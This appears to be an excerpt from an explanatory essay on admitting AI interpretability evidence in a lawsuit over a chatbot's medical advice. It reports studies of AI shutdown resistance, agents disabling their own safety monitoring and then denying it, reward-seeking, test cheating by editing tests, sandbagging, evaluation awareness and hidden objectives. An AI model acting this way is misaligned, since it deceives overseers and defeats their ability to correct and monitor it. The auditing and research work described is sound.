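In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recalculated the faithfulness score for the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which its discoverers had reported as 87%. The same circuit could score above 100% or below zero under other reasonable procedures, which differed in details such as whether to switch off whole components or only the connections between them. Miller and his co-authors also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination of choices.

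Even the order of averaging can give two analysts different results without either making a mistake. Suppose the full model scores the right answer above the wrong one by 4 points on one prompt and 1 point on another, while the circuit alone does so by 2 points on each. An analyst who averages the margins first finds that the circuit's margin is 2/2.5, or 80%, of the full model's. An analyst who calculates a percentage for each prompt gets 50% and 200%, which average 125%.

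The value that replaces a switched-off activation can change what a circuit must do to pass a test. Setting components to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must include the components that supply it. Using average values preserves that information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Miller and colleagues conclude that nobody can identify the best circuit for a set of prompts without specifying how they will test it. Two experts may therefore disagree because their tests required different things of the circuit, and a lawyer should find that out at deposition rather than at trial.

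The scores also varied widely between prompts. The GPT-2 circuit matched the full model well on average but not on many individual sentences. An average of 87% over a thousand medical conversations would not show that a circuit explains the one conversation in dispute, so the expert has to report the score for that conversation separately.

### Replies from circuit researchers

The main defence of circuit search is that circuits with different structures can perform the same function. Makou and colleagues searched for circuits in five Pythia models as they copied sequences of either common or rare tokens. The 75 resulting circuits differed in structure, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a shared core was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues call these misleading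 differences "phantom specialization". When they trained small models to follow two separate rules, the same methods detected a difference in function.

The August experiment is a reason not to assume that every disagreement is harmless in this way. Its circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, close to what chance would produce. If two circuits were each right 70% of the time, independently of each other, they would agree on 58% of examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.015.

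The two results are compatible because Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the inputs, while the August experiment changed the method. Opposing experts can find out which situation they are in by exchanging circuits and running each one on the other's test conversations. They should keep only the connections in each circuit, because Makou and colleagues found that also keeping the components' other outgoing connections could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

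#### Certified circuits

Makou and colleagues recommend repeating a search and keeping only the connections that most runs select. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn a similar idea into a mathematical guarantee. They delete examples from the dataset at random, run the search, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component stays in the circuit only if nearly all the runs include it. If $p$ is the chance of deleting each example and $\tau$ is the share of runs that must agree, the included components stay the same after any change to as many as

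$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, $r$ is 1, so it covers adding, removing or replacing a single example. Covering 59 changes with the same $\tau$ would require deleting about 99% of the examples each time, which is feasible only with a large dataset. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits performed as well as ordinary ones on the original tasks with 38% to 75% fewer connections.

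With a certified circuit, an expert could answer a lawyer who suggests that she chose her example conversations to suit her client. Certification doesn't cover her other choices, so two experts with certified circuits could still contradict each other because they used different metrics. Anani and colleagues also have no results yet for language models larger than GPT-2 small.

#### A common benchmark

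The field has no single approved method for all experts to use, though courts might prefer one. It does have the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which compares methods on the same models and tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two strategies for finding circuits worked particularly well in a competition that used the benchmark: combining several search methods, and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that averaging several methods with equal weights gave the best scores, but leaves open whether this would work on other benchmarks or model designs.

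A method with a good benchmark score is a sensible default, and an expert who uses one can show that she did not invent her procedure for the case. However, the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits across a range of sizes, so a high score does not show that a different measure of faithfulness would give the same ranking, or that the circuit is specific to the behaviour in dispute.

### What the expert's report should contain

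There is no accepted standard for what an interpretability expert should disclose. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that the field needs one. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about the same mechanism. A third team later found that both were partly right, but that they could not be compared directly because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues want researchers to build a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, and to develop guidelines from what they learn there. They warn that passing a checklist would not prove a study correct.

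A court cannot wait for that platform, so the expert has to supply the same information in her report. The greatest danger is selective reporting, which does not require dishonesty. Suppose only 10% of the defensible analyses support the family. An expert who tries 20 of them, chosen independently, has an 88% chance ($1 - 0.9^{20}$) of finding at least one that does. If she reports only that one, the other side cannot tell from her report how unusual it is.

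At a minimum, the report should include:

- a plan, dated before the main analysis, with the exact statement she set out to test and the result that would have counted against it;
- the reasonable options for every analytic choice, with a published source or a reason for each;
- the result of every analysis she ran, including searches that found nothing, software that failed and conversations she could not trace;
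- the code, settings, random seeds, software versions and model hash, so that the other side can repeat the work;
- the results of her controls, including values from other conversations and circuits for unrelated tasks;
- the stability of any circuit under resampling;
- the share of all the analyses that support her statement, broken down by each major choice.

Lee and colleagues support the first item by arguing that many explanations of a model's internals cannot fail, because nobody has said in advance which result would refute them. For resampling, Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 repetitions and an average Jaccard index above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. They describe that threshold as tentative, so a lawyer should not present it as a rule of the field.

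The August study includes a protocol for the last item. The analyst lists the defensible options, writes a program that converts each result into a statement, and reports the share of analyses that gave the most common statement. A regulator who tolerates 5% disagreement would accept a statement only if at least 95% of the analyses gave it. This suits a courtroom because the judge does not have to decide which metric is best. But the company could lower the share by adding eccentric options, and the family could raise it by leaving out unfavorable ones. The two experts should try to agree on the list before either runs an analysis, and the judge can rule on the few options they still dispute.

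If the family's expert claims only that reducing the model's tendency to agree changes its advice, she avoids most of the disagreements about circuit search, but she still has choices to make. She might consider three ways of identifying the tendency, four layers, two strengths of intervention and five samples of conversations, which makes 120 analyses. Suppose the intervention at least halves the rate at which the model endorses stopping the medicine in 96 of them. The modal share, which is the proportion of analyses that reach the most common finding, is then 80%. The flip rate, which is the chance that two analyses picked at random disagree, is 32%. Her lawyer will quote the 80% and the company's lawyer the 32%, so she should explain to the jury that both numbers describe the same results.

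The analyst must not tell the court that her statement is 80% likely to be true. All three ways of identifying the tendency might actually pick up something else, such as a warm tone. All 120 analyses would then share the mistake, and comparing them would not reveal it.

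## Proving a disposition, and testing experts on known answers

The family's 120 analyses all concern one man's conversation. The family also wants its expert to say that the model was disposed to give such advice, which is harder to prove but would point to a defect in the product and weaken the company's claim that the man's prompts were to blame.

Courts distrust similar reasoning about people. Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars a party from using a person's character to prove that the person acted in character on a particular occasion. A model is not a person, so the rule's text does not cover it. But the company can fairly object that jurors who hear the model called "sycophantic" may stop asking what produced this reply.

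### What a claim about disposition must contain

No experiment could contradict the claim "The model is sycophantic," because it specifies no conditions. A better version would be: "When an adult says he is stopping a medicine because of a mild side effect, and stopping it is dangerous, this version of the model, under the company's hidden instructions, endorses stopping in at least half of its replies."

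Small changes in the test conditions can reverse the finding. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no malicious or harmful answers to a standard set of test questions. When the researchers took the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip" and changed "a road trip" to "a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were harmful. In another experiment, 90% of the training examples contained insecure code. Fewer than 0.4% of the resulting model's answers to the standard questions were harmful, but 25% were harmful when the instructions asked for the answer as a piece of Python code.

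An expert who tests 5,000 general medical conversations could therefore miss a tendency that appears only when the user says he feels fine. She should report the rate for each kind of conversation as well as the average. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmful answers to some questions became rarer as the share of bad training data grew, although the average rate of harmful answers rose.

She also has to show that the same internal cause operates throughout the range. Suppose she identifies an agreement pattern from conversations about blood thinners, and suppressing it cuts endorsements in those conversations from 70% to 20%. In conversations about insulin and epilepsy drugs, suppressing the same pattern cuts endorsements only from 65% to 60%. The model is disposed to give bad advice about all these medicines, but her explanation holds only for blood thinners.

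Finally, she should make a prediction that could fail. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions partly as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. The expert could measure the agreement pattern in 100 new conversations, write down which ones will end in an endorsement, and only then generate the replies. If she gets 90 right, but a doctor who read only the patients' messages gets 88 right, the internal measurement adds almost nothing.

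### Directions that track traits

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. Researchers calculate it by averaging the activations over replies that show the trait and subtracting the average over replies that don't:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, did this for 53 traits in two open models. They steered the models along each vector, and one of the two models then scored all the replies, including its own, from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it, and steerable if it scored below 70 without steering but gained at least 10 points with it. Sycophancy was among the traits that gained the most.

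This is a problem for anyone who wants to offer a large steering effect as proof of a disposition. On this scheme, a large gain usually means that the model did not show the trait strongly without steering. Seventeen of the traits described how a clinician might behave. By default, both models showed empathy and trustworthiness, and neither showed any trait that a psychologist had marked as undesirable. Premature reassurance, for example, appeared strongly only with steering. These results come from single replies, so they don't rule out a tendency that builds up over several evenings. Still, the family's expert should start with how often the unaltered model endorses stopping, and use the vector only to investigate why.

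There is some evidence that these directions last. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed four traits, including sycophancy, across training checkpoints and found that their vectors remained informative in later stages of training. The paper describes a vector as a summary of what a model represents, not a complete account of the mechanism.

#### Broad misconduct after narrow training

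Some of the best evidence for an internal cause of a disposition comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, and when they then asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for the cause. They compared each feature's average activity before and after the fine-tuning, took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each. Ten had a strong effect on misaligned answers. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned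 answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned versions reduced them. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models in their main set of experiments.

The feature also gave an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the behavioural test for misalignment. The score rose only with larger shares of bad data, between 25% and 75%. A court should find a feature that gave early warning more persuasive than one that someone picked out after seeing the bad replies.

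Wang and colleagues point out that this was a fairly easy audit. They knew which behaviour to look for, it appeared often, and they were comparing a model before and after a short period of extra training. The family's expert also knows the behaviour, but the company's training was probably much longer and more varied. The feature's name, "toxic persona", would also mislead a jury in a case about wrong medical advice, because steering with the feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate. "Feature 10", its number in the paper, would be a fairer name.

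The company might reply that it later retrained the model and removed the problem. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of correct code were enough to reduce a misaligned model's score to 0.1%. But Dubiński and colleagues gave models trained on insecure code up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, and the models could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original bad data. To show that retraining worked, an expert therefore has to test prompts like those that caused the problem, as well as a standard set.

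### Test awareness in recent system cards

All these rates come from tests, and a model may behave differently when it classifies a conversation as a test. The usual sign of this is a remark in the model's written reasoning, but its activations can contain the same information even when the text doesn't mention it. Developers now report on this in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks.

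Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* included experiments that suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test. In April 2026, Anthropic reported similar experiments on Claude Mythos Preview and measured awareness that the model had not put into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third party's summary of that report, says this awareness was detected internally in about 29% of the audit scenarios. A lawyer should check the original report before using the figure. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an activation monitor found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

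In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that its interpretability work indicates the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive". A plaintiff's lawyer would want to quote that statement. An expert who relies on it should explain what Anthropic measured, because a representation of wrongdoing is not the same as the knowledge that a legal claim may require.

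In the blood-thinner case, a model that endorses stopping in 70% of the expert's test conversations might do so at a different rate with real patients if it can tell when it is being tested. The expert could suppress the direction for test awareness and see whether the rate changes. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) tried this on a model they had trained to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, more often in tests than in ordinary use. Steering made the model behave in tests as it did in ordinary use. They took the steering vector from the original model, before they planted the trait.

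With a natural trait, nobody knows the right answer. According to the same third-party summary, suppressing test awareness in Mythos Preview made the model cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception. The extra cooperation could be how the model behaves outside tests, or the edit could have weakened its refusals by accident. It would be safer to make the tests less recognisable. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. Real patients' messages from the company's logs should work better than invented ones.

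### Rival explanations of the same misconduct

Even a well-measured behaviour can have more than one explanation. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that some models sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down partway through a set of maths problems. This looks like self-preservation, but the models may have been trying to finish the problems.

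In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tested these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro for Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They ran 1,000 episodes under each condition and counted how often the model complied with the shutdown immediately.

| Conditions | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| The user asks for the answers, and the shutdown warning comes as a surprise | 7% |
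| The user says in advance that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The user adds that this takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The user also says that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The shutdown request comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

If the model had a strong drive to survive, the threat of replacement should have brought the resistance back, and finishing the maths should not have removed it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain most of the behaviour. Their 7% figure also makes the original behaviour look worse than it was, because they counted any delay as a failure, including an attempt to save the answers.

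Critics replied that a model may have a reason to avoid shutdown and still obey an explicit order not to act on it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that they have not ruled out a mild preference for survival, and claim only that this setting can't reveal one. The exact wording of the prompts also mattered. Palisade's own clarified prompts had left some resistance, and they worked less well than the new ones when the DeepMind team tried them. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's paper on more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, describes the models as subverting the shutdown to complete their task. It also reports that, surprisingly, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user.

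None of these findings required examining activations. The company's expert could run a similar test by adding one sentence to the chatbot's hidden instructions, stating that a patient's safety takes precedence over his wishes. If endorsements fell from 70% to zero, that would weaken any claim that the model had an overpowering drive to please. It would also give the family a reasonable alternative design that requires only one added sentence.

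Sometimes even a model's developer can't choose between explanations of its behavior. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI has far better access to its models than any outside expert will get. If a witness can establish what an agent did but not why, she should say so, and neither side should treat the missing explanation as evidence for its theory.

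#### Training in contrasting beliefs

Rewording a prompt won't separate two explanations if the model treats the rewording itself as a test. In July 2026, Højmark and his co-authors, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to avoid this problem. They wanted to measure reward-seeking, which means doing whatever the model believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training. A model that is honest because its developers want honesty will normally behave the same as one that is honest because the grader rewards it.

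Højmark and colleagues made two copies of the same model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that wants honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed the two. The documents never described a model acting on these preferences, so the copies could not simply imitate an example. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and had a reason to break the promise to complete a coding task. The measure is

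$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader rewards completion}) - R(\text{grader rewards honesty})$$

where $R$ is the rate of broken promises. For a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, the rates were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an early checkpoint they were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16.

They also tested the method on models whose preferences they had planted, so they knew the right answers. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified which of three models favoured the grader, which the user and which the company's leadership. On three other sets of tasks, it rated the model trained to please users as slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this more to that model's weak training than to the method. They may be right, but a cross-examiner would present the results as three errors.

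The method has two other weaknesses in court. It changes the weights, so the expert has to argue that the altered copies still reveal something about the original. And if she finds no gap, the documents may have failed to instil the belief. Even so, the study's claim has the right form, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a property of a model on a stated range of inputs and limit their conclusions to what they tested.

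With permission to retrain copies of the company's model, the family's expert could adapt the experiment. The expert would train one copy on documents stating that patients want reassurance and the company wants warnings, and another on documents stating the opposite. If both copies gave advice that followed the patients' supposed wishes, that would be good evidence of a tendency to please users over the company. If the advice followed the company's supposed wishes instead, the result would weaken the family's case.

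### Blind tests on models with planted traits

Researchers who study a known behaviour can fool themselves in ways that are hard to detect. A blind test guards against this. One team trains a model to have a hidden trait, and other teams, who don't know what it is, try to find it.

The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in how training scores replies, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four auditing teams found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which had neither the weights nor the training data, failed to find it.

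Three out of four is not an error rate that anyone should quote without its margin. Let $p$ be the chance that a team succeeds. The usual exact 95% interval excludes values of $p$ so low that three or more successes would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and values so high that three or fewer would occur less than 2.5% of the time:

$$4p^3(1-p) + p^4 = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.19, \qquad 1 - p^4 = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.99$$

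The experiment shows that skilled people can find a hidden objective, but the result is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. It is also weak evidence that access to the weights matters. If one team was bound to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the weights.

#### AuditBench and automated auditors

Human teams are expensive, and a team that knows the answer can't be tested on the same problem again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent instead. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, using two methods of planting and two of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the planted behaviour at the end of each run, and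 the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The most helpful added tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58%. Tools that read or changed activations helped less. They raised the average rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but on the models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

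Steering a model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent wasted time following these up. If the family's expert steers the chatbot towards honesty and it produces a statement that it wanted to please the man, the company should cite this result in response.

The planted behaviour closest to the family's case was deferring to users. With chat alone, the agent found it in 17 of 64 runs. When the agent could also read results from Petri, a tool that turns short written scenarios into long conversations with the target, it found the behaviour in 41 of 64. A tendency to defer may be easier to see over several messages than in one reply, so the family's expert should prioritise long conversations over elaborate measurements.

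Despite these results, access to the weights can still help. Sheshadri and colleagues report that chat access was not enough to identify the models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that deliberately underperformed on tests. In AuditBench itself, adding sparse autoencoders helped the agent find one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. The agent also used some tools badly, and didn't try one of them at all in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, so a newer agent might do better with the same tools.

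The success rates are higher than they would be under courtroom conditions in one respect, because a witness doesn't get ten guesses. They also count only missed behaviours. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that had none.

#### Whether planted traits resemble natural ones

A trait that researchers add in a short, separate stage of training may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, whereas a natural trait may be more spread out. The tools' success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the trait. The average success rate over all tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods, in which the models learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the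 hardest, in which they learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Nobody knows which of these combinations a company's ordinary training most resembles.

But planted traits can also be harder to find than natural ones. The researchers trained these models to hide what they were doing, and a company has no reason to train its chatbot to hide that it agrees too much. Flattery was one of the behaviours the agent reliably found through chat alone, because it appeared in ordinary replies. AuditBench's average may therefore understate how well an expert can find an open tendency like that.

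A reasonable compromise is to use models that someone else trained for another purpose. Højmark and his colleagues did this with two models from Redwood Research, a safety group, that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one style of code, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in one original model to 86 in its cheating version, and from 2 to 15 for the other pair. The models had learned to cheat through reward rather than from examples researchers wrote to demonstrate cheating, which is closer to how a commercial model might develop an unwanted behaviour.

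### A proficiency test for the witness

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a report on methods such as fingerprint and bullet comparison. It distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown that it gives repeatable and accurate results, with a measured error rate. It is valid as applied if the examiner can use it properly and did so in the case at hand. These match requirements (c) and (d) of Rule 702. Blind tests on open models are evidence of foundational validity, but not that the family's expert can get the right answer on the company's model.

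PCAST thought that experience and professional judgement could not replace a test on known answers. An interpretability expert will usually have no such record. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, proposed a new branch of forensic science for AI failures and listed a known error rate among the things that courts would expect from it. The expert could supply one by taking a test before she testifies:

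- A neutral third party prepares 60 unpublished models. Thirty have a planted tendency to endorse stopping medicines, and 30 do not.
- Some of the models without it have a similar but harmless trait, such as a warm tone, to catch a method that confuses the two.
- The third party plants the tendency in several ways, because the method of planting affects how easy it is to find.
- The expert doesn't know how many models have the tendency. She uses the same written procedure and the same amount of time as in the case.
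- She gives one answer for each model, and the parties agree beforehand how to count "I can't tell".
- A second analyst takes the same test using only chat, to show whether the internal methods add anything.

Suppose she makes no mistakes on the 30 models without the tendency. Her false positive rate could still be well above zero. If the true rate is $e$, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent trials is $(1-e)^n$. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of a perfect score is

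$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which for $n = 30$ is 9.5%. A handy approximation is $3/n$, or 10%.

| Trials | Errors | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

The same limit applies to her misses on the other 30 models. With a perfect score on all 60, her detection rate could be as low as 90.5% and her false positive rate as high as 9.5%. At those limits, a positive finding would be about 9.5 times as common in models with the tendency as in models without it. That is useful evidence, but much weaker than a jury would infer from "she has never been wrong."

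The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty copies of one open model trained with the same recipe may be closer to one trial than to thirty, because a method that works on one will probably work on the rest. Repeating the analysis 16 times on each model would not fix this. The third party should use several base models and recipes, even if that means fewer copies of each.

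To connect the result to the case, the third party could plant the tendency in a few copies of the company's own model, on the company's machines. This would be the most relevant part of the test but also the smallest, so even five correct answers out of five would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 45%.

Finding the tendency also would not prove that it caused the advice the man received. To test the expert's opinion on the cause, the third party would need some models that have the tendency but give the dangerous advice for another reason, such as failing to recognise an obscure brand name. An expert who blamed the tendency in those models too would be making the mistake that matters most in this case.

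## How a judge would apply the reliability rules

The family's expert has taken her blind test and disclosed every analysis she ran, and the company now asks the judge to exclude her. DeVito and Jurs, in *Scientific Models and Computer Tiers*, a 2025 law article on machine evidence, note that judges can decide such a challenge by any procedure they like, though many hold a hearing. She wants to give the jury three opinions, and the judge should rule on each separately:

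- **Probe reading:** "Just before the reply, the model's activations contained the information that this patient would be in danger if he stopped."
- **Intervention:** "When I reduced the model's tendency to agree in this conversation, it endorsed stopping in 20% of its replies instead of 70%."
- **Disposition:** "When an adult says he is stopping a medicine because of a mild side effect, and stopping is dangerous, this version endorses stopping in at least half of its replies."

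The disposition opinion is the most likely to reach the jury, because it rests on counting replies. A judge could either admit or exclude the intervention. The judge will probably exclude the probe reading unless it rebuts an argument the company makes.

### Qualifications and fit

Qualifications should be the easiest part of the hearing. The National Academies describe a case in which a trial judge rejected an environmental expert because he had worked on industrial waste rather than sewage from apartment complexes. The appeals court disagreed because he had long experience with contaminants and had dealt with sewage in residential neighbourhoods. By the same reasoning, a researcher who has spent years on open models is qualified to analyse a commercial one. The company will ask how many models of this size she has worked on, but a low number is mostly relevant to whether her method works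 at that size. Her qualifications are weakest in medicine. All three opinions depend on stopping having been dangerous, so a doctor has to establish that and should also decide which replies count as endorsing stopping.

Rule 702(a) requires testimony that helps the jury. In one decision quoted by the National Academies, the court said that any advance in the jury's understanding is enough, but under *Daubert* the opinion must also "fit" the dispute. The probe reading fits if the company argues that its chatbot could not have recognised the danger. Otherwise it is open to challenge, because the expert must admit that her result does not show that the model used information about the danger when it wrote the reply. If the company then concedes that the model could recognise the danger, the probe cannot help the jury decide any remaining issue.

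The intervention fits much better, because the parties disagree about whether the model's tendency or the man's prompts produced the advice. The experiment doesn't show that the company's training created that tendency, and the company will raise this, but an expert need not prove the whole case. In *United States v. King*, a prosecution over clinics that prescribed painkillers, a medical expert could not say that any particular prescription was illegitimate. The appeals court still upheld his testimony about how the clinics differed from ordinary ones.

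*King* supports the disposition opinion too. The expert can say how the chatbot usually treats patients like this man, which bears directly on whether the design was defective. It is fair to ask the expert whether this rate shows why the chatbot gave *him* that answer, and the judge may tell the jury that the rate alone doesn't establish the reason.

### Sufficient facts or data

Under Rule 702(b), the judge asks whether the expert relied on enough facts or data. The National Academies' example is *Stephens v. Union Pacific*, in which a man blamed his cancer on asbestos that his father had brought home on work clothes. His experts had no information about how much asbestos the father was exposed to at work, so the court rejected their conclusion that the son's exposure had been significant.

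The comparable gap in the blood-thinner case would be a missing part of the model's input. The family can point out that with 1,000 replies with the change and 1,000 without it, the difference is 50 percentage points and the margin of error is less than four. The company should ask the expert whether the hidden instructions and stored memories in her experiment were the ones its servers used that evening. If she guessed them, she sampled replies to a different conversation, and the size of her sample doesn't correct that. The judge should then exclude the intervention unless she can show that the result holds under every plausible version of the missing text.

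A modest sample may be enough to show the disposition, but it has to support the exact words she uses. If the model endorses stopping in 55% of 400 independent test conversations, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 4.9 points, so the result barely supports "at least half." With 200 conversations, the margin is 6.9 points and the true rate could be 48%. The company's best question is where she got the conversations, since 400 messages written by the family's lawyers wouldn't represent real patients.

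If none of the probe's 2,500 labelled conversations ran over several evenings, the judge could find the data sufficient for short conversations but insufficient for the one at issue, which did run that long.

The interpretability expert also has to address unfavourable research. The National Academies cite an expert whose 2019 report linked a diabetes drug to pancreatic cancer without independently reviewing studies since 2015 that had found no causal relationship. The trial judge relied on that omission, and the appeals court approved. If an interpretability expert doesn't mention the failed deception probes, or the circuits that did no better than circuits for unrelated tasks, the company can make the same argument.

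### The five *Daubert* factors

On **testing**, the family can cite *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), about a DNA program called STRmix. As DeVito and Jurs summarise it, the Sixth Circuit held that the program only had to be testable. It is harder to decide what to test. The federal judges' reference manual now has a chapter on AI, and in a summary for a law blog, the litigator Dellefave lists the algorithm, the mathematics, the training data and the whole system as candidates. In this case, the judge should want tests of the expert's method as well as the chatbot, and should ask her, "What result would have made you drop this opinion?" For the intervention, an expert with a dated plan can answer that she would have dropped the opinion if random changes of the same size had lowered the rate as much. She has no equally good answer for the probe, because nobody has an independent record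 of what the model represented.

On **peer review**, she can produce published papers on all her methods. But the company will raise the fact that nobody outside the lawsuit has reviewed her analysis of this model, because the weights are secret. Dellefave reports that credible peer review of an AI system requires access to its algorithm, weights and training data. The Sixth Circuit was again more forgiving in *Gissantaner*, where it did not insist on independent reviewers.

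When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the judges preferred research that experts had done for reasons other than a lawsuit. Experts without such research had to explain their method precisely and point to an objective source that supported it. That preference makes sense for a claim about how a kind of model behaves in general, but little sense for the intervention, because nobody would have studied this man's conversation before his family sued. The National Academies make the same point about doctors, who can't research the cause of a patient's injury before the injury happens.

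The **error rate** may be the probe's weakest point, even though it got 98% of its test conversations right, because the company will ask for its error rate on real patients. Dellefave recommends asking a similar question about any AI evidence, which is whether the developer measured errors on the population in the case or on an idealised laboratory sample. For the intervention, the expert can offer her blind test, though even a perfect score on 60 models would leave a false positive rate of 9.5% plausible. Unless that test included models that gave the bad advice for some other reason, her causal opinion has no known error rate. For the disposition, she needs only the sampling margin and the error rate of whoever labelled the replies.

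No professional body sets **standards** for interpretability. In *Kumho Tire*, the expert judged tyres by four signs he had chosen himself. Some of those signs indicated improper inflation, yet he ruled it out as the cause, and the Supreme Court upheld his exclusion. The company's lawyer will therefore ask her, "Who besides you decided that this was the right way to measure agreement?" Her best answer is a protocol that both experts agreed on before either ran an analysis. Without one, the company can argue that two reasonable analyses could disagree, and it can cite the 32% flip rate from the earlier example.

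Whether the method has **general acceptance** depends on how broadly the judge describes it. Researchers widely accept that changing an activation is a good way to test whether an output depends on it, but they don't widely agree that a direction in a large commercial model should be called a "tendency to agree". The company should read the expert a published warning about her method and ask whether she disagrees with it.

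| Factor | Probe reading | Intervention | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Helps, if the probe works on drugs it was not trained on | Helps, if random changes have little effect | Helps |
| Peer review | Helps on the method | Helps on the method, with nothing on this model | Helps on the method |
| Error rate | Known for test conversations, doubtful for real patients | Hurts, without a blind test of causal claims | Helps |
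| Standards | Hurts | Hurts, unless the experts agreed a protocol | Neutral, since ordinary survey practice applies |
| General acceptance | Helps for "contained information", hurts for "knew" | Helps for the experiment, hurts for the label | Helps for the rate, hurts for an internal cause |

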